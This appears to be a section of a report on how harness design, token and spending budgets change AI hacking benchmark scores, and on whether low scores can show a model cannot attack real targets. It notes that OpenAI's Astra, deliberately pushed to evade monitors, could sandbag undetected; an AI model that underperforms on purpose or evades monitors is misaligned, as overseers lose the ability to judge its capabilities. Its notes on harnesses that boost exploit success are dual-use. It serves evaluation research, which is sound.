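A hacking score depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model. Testers fix the harness and budget in advance, mostly to control costs and keep models comparable, but an attacker can choose both and change them after a failure.

Seemingly trivial settings can matter even in a quiz with no tools. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks of security questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. The software for one benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break, which left nothing to grade in Qwen3.6's answers. Letting the model finish its answers raised its score by 85.9 points.

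### From 36% to 100% on Cybench

In the CTF-ABACUS audit, six strong models from 2026 recovered a median of 36% of the flags in Cybench, while Anthropic reported 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The audit's limit of $3 per attempt can't fully explain the gap, because five of the same six models solved between 43.9% and 94.1% of the challenges under lower limits in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest with a limit of $0.75 per attempt, while the other four had $2.10.

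The tests differed in several other ways:

- Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planning agent delegates work to other agents, so several agents shared the $3. Kassianik and colleagues used one agent in a simple loop of running a command and reading the result.
- Kassianik and colleagues let the agent submit up to three flags per attempt.
- The audit included at least one broken challenge, while Anthropic had left out challenges that it could not get to run.
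- Anthropic's two models were not among the audit's six.

All of these changed at once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap each one caused. But the harness and the faulty challenges are now more likely explanations than the spending limit.

Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, one of the audit's models, has Cybench results from several set-ups. The best are in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harness of the same name designed to improve the performance of cheap open models. The harness splits an attack into stages and gives the agents expert advice for each one. A planner proposes up to three routes, and other agents try them in parallel, sharing a memory of what has worked and what has failed.

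| Harness | Limit per challenge | Solved by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop (Kassianik and colleagues) | $2.10 | 73.5% |
| Simple loop (Wang, Guo and colleagues) | 8 hours | 82.5% |
| OpenCode, a general coding harness | 8 hours | 87.5% |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit | 8 hours | 97.5% |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit | 10 hours for the one unsolved challenge | 100% |

The last three harness results are close together. OpenCode and DoGNAVY-Exploit differ by four challenges out of 40, which could be luck.

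Harnesses can make a larger difference with a weaker model. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested one mid-level model in five harnesses on 33 Cybench challenges. The harnesses solved between 7 and 15. The one that solved seven stops after $10 or 100 turns, so its score reflects its budget as well as its design. Claude Code and Codex both solved 15, but Claude Code's runs cost $5,122 in total and Codex's cost $1,713. When four harnesses worked in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19.

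Results from ordinary programming are a reason to be careful with such comparisons. In an example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most harness comparisons use single runs. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

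Some pairings of model and harness did affect the score. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time. The improvement from 15 to 19 challenges out of 33 is also about 12 points, on an even smaller test.

### More tokens, more solves

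AISI limits its tests by tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier CTFs, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its cyber ranges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on CTFs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

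Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of points, b. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. These costs add up for a tester who repeats many tasks several times, but they are very small for an attacker who wants to break into one company.

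Even these limits were too low to measure the models' full ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early and the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. No model finished that range on less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

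However, the models in AISI's set-up learned whether they had succeeded, which attackers often can't do against real targets. The same study measured the effect of such feedback only outside cybersecurity. On a set of very hard exam questions, the chance to resubmit answers added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Extra tokens may therefore help less against real targets, particularly where the attacker has no other way to check an attempt.

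### Time horizons depend on the limit

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a given probability, which AISI sets at 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps this low limit on purpose, although it understates what models can do. A fixed limit makes old and new models comparable. Without the limit, success rates would not fall to 80% at any task length, so AISI could not calculate the horizon. The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the limit.

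A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. Among models from the past year, the higher limit also made the trend about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had described a 12-hour task as its longest. Even so, a forecast based on the lower limit would probably underestimate both the level and the speed of progress.

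### How cost changes the ranking

When the budget is set in dollars, models with cheaper tokens can use more of them. Shi and colleagues tested this on 615 tasks in which the agent had 90 minutes to find a flaw without a description, trigger it and repair it. The table shows how often each model completed all three steps.

| Model | $1 limit per task | $5 limit | $10 limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
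| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not run |

Opus 4.5 ranked last with a $1 limit and third with a $10 limit, which more than half of its runs hit. Without a limit, it had the highest score in the table, though the others might have improved too. Its successor, Opus 4.6, rose from 37.9% to 62.6% on a larger set of tasks when the researchers removed the limit. The harness also affected scores. Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.6% in Claude Code but 5.4% in OpenHands, which used up its budget by reading whole files when a short extract would have been enough.

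Cost-aware scoring includes the cost of success as well as the success rate. The usual measure is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Kassianik and colleagues calculated this for Cybench and also checked which successes would still have occurred under a $0.80 limit.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Cost per success at $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
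| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 79.5% | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 76.2% | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 9.4% | $0.42 |

(The $0.80 figure for Opus 4.8 comes from a separate run, in which it solved 74.4% within the full limit.)

Cost per success is misleading without the success rate. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more challenges than GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna cost less per success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, but only because it refused about 91% of the attempts and spent almost nothing on them. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%.

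The reversal is much larger on ExploitGym. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 in their harness cost $4.80 per task and produced about 19 exploits per $1,000, while GPT-5.6 cost about $147 per task. If the $147 applies to Sol, its 30.3% success rate means about two exploits per $1,000. A criminal with thousands of possible victims might prefer GLM-5.2, while a government trying to break into one particular system would care more about the success rate. Either might pay less than list price, since some attackers use stolen or illegally resold access.

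### Is it the system or the model?

Companies that build harnesses tend to argue that most of the ability lies in the system around the model, as AISLE did after its experiments with small models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) concludes that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input", citing MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to prove it by triggering the flaw. MDASH scored 88.45% on the main version of CyberGym using generally available models. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, the rival named in GeekWire's *Microsoft’s multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic’s Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, was next on the leaderboard at 83.1%.

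By August, TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* had reported a score of 97% for a system that mainly used Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. TrendAI claims that a better system adds 50 points, compared with a few for a better model.

The CyberGym scores don't support such a strong claim. MDASH's lead of about five points is roughly the size of the grading error that Ding and Wu found in GLM-5.3's score. TrendAI developed its system over 60 rounds and gave it a memory of successful inputs, which it reused on other flaws in the same projects. About 30% of its solutions involved no language model. Its score shows what a team can achieve after a lot of practice on one set of software. An attacker could prepare for a favourite target in the same way, but the score is weaker evidence of how well the system would work on unfamiliar code.

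Outside the benchmark, MDASH helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical, and found all 21 flaws planted in an unpublished driver with no false positives. But Microsoft doesn't report how the same models did in a simple harness, so these results also don't show how much of the success came from the system rather than the models.

That separation takes at least two models and two harnesses, with every combination tested. Wang, Guo and colleagues come close to this on ExploitGym by comparing their own results with public ones from Claude Code:

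| Model | Exploits in Claude Code | Exploits in DoGNAVY-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 79 |
| GLM-5.3 | 130 | 157 |

The elaborate harness, DoGNAVY-Exploit, doubled GLM-5.2's total but added only 21% to that of the stronger model, GLM-5.3. Switching from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in Claude Code more than tripled the total, and GLM-5.3 in Claude Code beat GLM-5.2 in DoGNAVY-Exploit. This suggests that the model matters more than the harness, and that better models gain less from an elaborate harness. But the comparison is uneven, because the Claude Code runs covered the full benchmark with six hours per task, while the DoGNAVY-Exploit runs had eight hours and covered only 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 485 with GLM-5.3. DoGNAVY-Exploit might have produced many more exploits on the remaining tasks.

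Other results also suggest that the model matters more than the harness. Liu and Han cite an agent benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, but by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges in a simple loop with about 20 tool calls per challenge, so a more elaborate system could have improved the score very little.

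Elaborate harnesses can still help strong models, even though any harness will look unnecessary on a nearly saturated test. The ARTEMIS harness had almost no advantage over a simpler one on Cybench, but it did far better on the university network, where the work was longer and less well defined. In DARPA's contest, too, reliable engineering mattered more than access to a particular model.

The two readings partly reflect different comparisons. Most of the difference between teams that can all buy similar models has to come from their systems, but the model usually matters more when comparing one generation of models with the next. An attacker can benefit from both by putting a new model into an existing harness, and Microsoft designed MDASH so that trying a new model takes a single configuration change.

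## Can a low score show that a model cannot attack real targets?

A low score may reflect the test more than the model, because a better harness or a bigger budget can multiply the score. Developers still use low scores to justify releasing models. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues set out what an argument that a model is unable to attack real targets would have to contain. They wrote it as a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

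The template starts from the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. In the worked example, the worry is that a model could help someone with a technical background but no hacking skill to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice security worker could. The tests are two sets of CTFs, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them, with pass marks based on how people at each level perform. Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

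1. Causing the harm takes certain skills.
2. The tests cover those skills.
3. The tests are no harder than the real task.
4. The testers got the model to perform at full strength.

If all four premises are true and the model still fails, it cannot cause the harm. But someone who is 90% sure of each premise, with independent doubts, should be only 66% sure of all four. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for another part of the template, about detecting new kinds of attack and taking the model offline. They found that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components required 99.3% confidence in each, which they thought would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

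### Where the premises are weak

A model that lacks a skill indispensable to an attack can't carry it out, however good it is at everything else. But few skills are indispensable, since an attacker who can't exploit a flaw may be able to use a stolen password. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least the easiest ways of causing serious harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This works only for known kinds of attack, so they propose watching for new kinds after release.

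The approach also relies on the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for AI. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a small reason to doubt this. Three of the four models Meta tested on Cybench solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, though each solved only one of the eight hard challenges.

Most tests are easier than real attacks because they guarantee a flaw, but they can be harder in other ways. For example, a range usually has one goal, while a real attacker may be able to choose among many targets. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead developers to choose tasks their model does badly on. Barrett and colleagues put the chance of this problem at 66%, but their estimate deserves little weight because the 50 simulated experts behind it were all copies of GPT-4o-mini.

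The hardest premise to defend is that testers saw the model's full strength. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains become small, and follow public leaderboards to learn what works for others. But attackers don't have to publish their methods, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on.

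A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical in 2024. Two years later, OpenAI deliberately pushed Astra to evade its monitors and found that it could sandbag undetected. This means testers might not notice if a model sandbagged, but it isn't evidence that Astra does so without being pushed.

For reasons like these, testers often describe their results as lower bounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in any safety assessment as a lower bound, and a developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does the same for the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually report average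 performance, while a model's upper limit is what it can achieve with ample resources and a person to clear incidental obstacles, such as a refusal or a failed connection.

An argument that a model cannot attack real targets needs an upper bound on the model's ability, but a test score gives only a lower bound. The only way to get an upper bound from it is to leave a margin, by setting the danger threshold well below the score that would be worrying. Goemans and colleagues recommend this, but the margin would have to be very large, since lifting a $1 spending limit raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark from 0.4% to 34.1%.

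### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company's first open-weight model, calls strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers. This sounds like a caution about CTFs, and few people dispute that a model can score well on them and still be harmless. But calling strong performance "necessary" takes the inability argument for granted, because it means that a model that scores poorly can't help real attackers.

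Past finds give some reason to doubt that a model needs a high CTF score to find real flaws. Google's Big Sleep, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro according to Willison (2024), found an exploitable flaw in SQLite in October 2024. In the original Cybench study, published that year, the best model solved 17.5% of the challenges in single attempts. Two months before Big Sleep's find, Team Atlanta's system, which IT Brew (2024) describes as based on a language model, found a different SQLite flaw in DARPA's semifinal. The teams in DARPA's final found 18 real flaws in 2025, when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 still solved fewer than half of Cybench's challenges in a simple harness.

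One reply is that these systems were much more than a model, and perhaps experts and fuzzers did the parts that the models could not. SC Media lists the tools in the framework that became Big Sleep, including a code browser, a debugger and a place to run Python scripts. Google had also pointed the system at recent code changes. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative told IT Brew that access to the source code was an important advantage. In DARPA's final, an ordinary fuzzer with no language model could find more than half of the planted flaws.

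This reply explains the contest results better than it explains Big Sleep. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reports that Google's researchers could not find the same flaw with traditional fuzzing. The reply also weakens the argument that a low score shows inability, because attackers can run fuzzers and build harnesses too. If expert tools let a weak model find real flaws, then testing the model without those tools does not test it at full strength. The tools also raised scores. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that Big Sleep's predecessor had improved on the best published results on CyberSecEval2, a benchmark from Meta.

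But these finds don't show that a system with a low CTF score could carry out a serious attack. The researchers reported the flaws rather than using them against anyone, and the flaw Team Atlanta found was of a type that usually only crashes a program. A low score in 2024 was poor evidence that a model couldn't help an expert find flaws, but it may still have been good evidence that the model couldn't break into a well-protected company unaided.

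### Why failing an easy test says more

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it is not dangerous if a dangerous model would rarely fail that test. Suppose that before testing a new model, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. The table uses invented failure rates for an easy test and a hard one.

| Test | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance that a model that fails is dangerous |
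|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 70% | 1.8% |
| Hard | 60% | 99% | 13% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the easy test, it is:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.018

Failing the easy test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%, while failing the hard test lowers it only to 13%, because most dangerous models fail that test too. This is one reason the zeros on CatastropheBench were weak evidence, even though that test uses current, real software. Barrett and colleagues include this point in a checklist for developers and give the example of replacing a particularly difficult test with an easier one.

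Meta tested four models on ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box. It told each model what kinds of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the result of that step and let it try the next. The models completed only 41 to 54% of the steps on average, and none took full control of any machine in ten attempts. Failing with this much help is stronger evidence that a model cannot attack real targets. But the models had only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta defends the time limit by saying successful attempts usually finished much sooner, but longer attempts might have been worthwhile with better tools.

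Easy tests stop being useful once strong models pass them, because a pass can't support a claim of inability and doesn't prove danger either. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school CTFs in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) because the challenges were too easy to be informative about risk, and it retired its whole CTF suite a year later. A small model's failure on Cybench is still informative about that model. But the strongest models fail only hard tests, which a dangerous model might fail too. The inability argument therefore gets weaker as models improve, possibly long before they become dangerous.

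### Which evidence carried each decision?

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's reasons for considering that model safe to release. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table compares these assessments with those of Meta, Reflection and OpenAI.

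| Assessor and model | Conclusion | Main evidence | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Below the critical threshold | Experts' tests on Hack The Box | Practice machines and networks |
| Meta, Code World Model | "Moderate" risk | Scores similar to or below those of three other open models | Puzzles and practice machines |
| Reflection, Beam | "Limited" risk | Low scores on hard CTFs and no completed scenario in an outside test | Puzzles and simulated attacks |
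| UK and US institutes, Kimi K3 | Well behind the best models, but able to attack small, weakly defended networks | Steps completed and one full run on The Last Ones, and no code execution on ExploitBench | A range and past flaws in a real browser engine |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Internal evaluations and expert judgement | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Astra, September 2026 | Critical | Working exploits for zero-days | A current browser and operating system |

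A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it would let a non-expert find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what existing public tools and research allow. Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85% on some knowledge tests and 7.5 points higher than an earlier Amazon model on Cybench, mostly because of gains on easy challenges. Amazon's experts then tried it on Hack The Box, first alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally as a person's assistant, which is a sensible way to test a threshold about helping people. They found a marginal improvement, "within 10% of human baseline", in cloud security testing. Krishna and colleagues give no other figure for this work, and the outside auditors they name reviewed risks other than hacking.

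Nova 2.0 Lite often analysed a flaw correctly without producing a working exploit. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education", but it could just as easily mean that the model needed only a good harness to produce an exploit.

Meta's framework covers automated takeovers of well-protected corporate networks and automated zero-day attacks on popular software, but Meta accepts that its tests don't measure performance in a full corporate environment. It argues instead that Code World Model adds nothing to what anyone can already download. With ten attempts per challenge, the model solved 25% of Cybench, and three other open models solved 17.5 to 27.5%. It solved one of Meta's 12 private exploit-writing tasks, and the others solved one or two.

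This comparison avoids some of the inability argument's problems, because a test that understates all four models equally can still rank them correctly. But it can't show that the models already available are harmless, and a long series of releases could all pass if each were only slightly better than the last. Meta also didn't retrain the model to be better at attacks, which someone who downloads it could do. OpenAI had done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before testing it on CTFs and a range. The retrained version performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 and stayed below the company's "High" threshold.

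Reflection tested Beam on 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. But it solved the second-most of the 14 hard challenges. Lack of skill alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Refusals may have lowered Beam's score, or the harness may have, since Reflection had not tuned it for security work. Reflection accepts that a better harness would probably raise the scores, but argues that this doesn't matter because Beam is so far from being able to run a difficult attack on its own.

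Irregular's separate test supports Reflection's view. Beam averaged 43 to 60% success on short tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially change the threat, but Reflection has published Beam's weights, so anyone can modify the model.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is more careful about what a low score means. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But one of K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps, and the institutes based their conclusion about small, weakly defended networks on that run. They were right to judge the danger by the successful run rather than the average, because an attacker can use whichever run works.

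On ExploitBench, K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. Even if the 41 results are treated as independent samples, zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, since 0.93⁴¹ is about 0.05. That rate could be enough for an attacker with hundreds of flaws to try. All 41 flaws were in the same browser engine. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, which used other software, K3 scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol is far better on ExploitBench.

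How much a low score shows also depends on why the model failed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. An attacker may be able to fix poor planning with a better harness, so a failure caused by poor planning is weaker evidence of safety.

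### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, but it didn't describe the tests behind this judgement. OpenAI treated safety as the claim that needed proof. It had no proof that Astra was dangerous, but it still tightened security and paused any internal work with the model if that work didn't yet meet the new rules.

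On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It cited the perfect ExploitBench score, despite its concern about memorization. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of real products. They supervised the tests for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could use up to 64 additional agents and search the web.

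After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used what it found to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

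Astra had successfully attacked real targets, so no proxy was needed. One verified success proves that a model can attack a particular target, but a failure doesn't show that another attempt would also have failed. This helps explain why the table's verdict of danger is based on real targets and its verdicts of low risk are based on artificial ones.

Still, OpenAI's wording requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the company describes full attacks on only two. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's new internal test, Sandbox Bench, covers more targets. Astra broke 10 of the 22 and Sol broke one, and all but one of the test's flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI built the test to find weak spots in the kinds of software it uses as a first layer of defence, with stronger barriers behind them. The Critical rating was therefore partly a judgement call. It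 was probably the right one, because underrating a dangerous model would be much worse than taking unnecessary precautions with a safer one.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause serious harm, so it argued that its safeguards would prevent such harm. In a test with prompts designed to get around those safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI has further monitoring for requests that get through. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on safeguards in the same way, because users can remove them. If a low score misleads these developers about what a model can do, they find out after its release, when they can no longer withdraw it.
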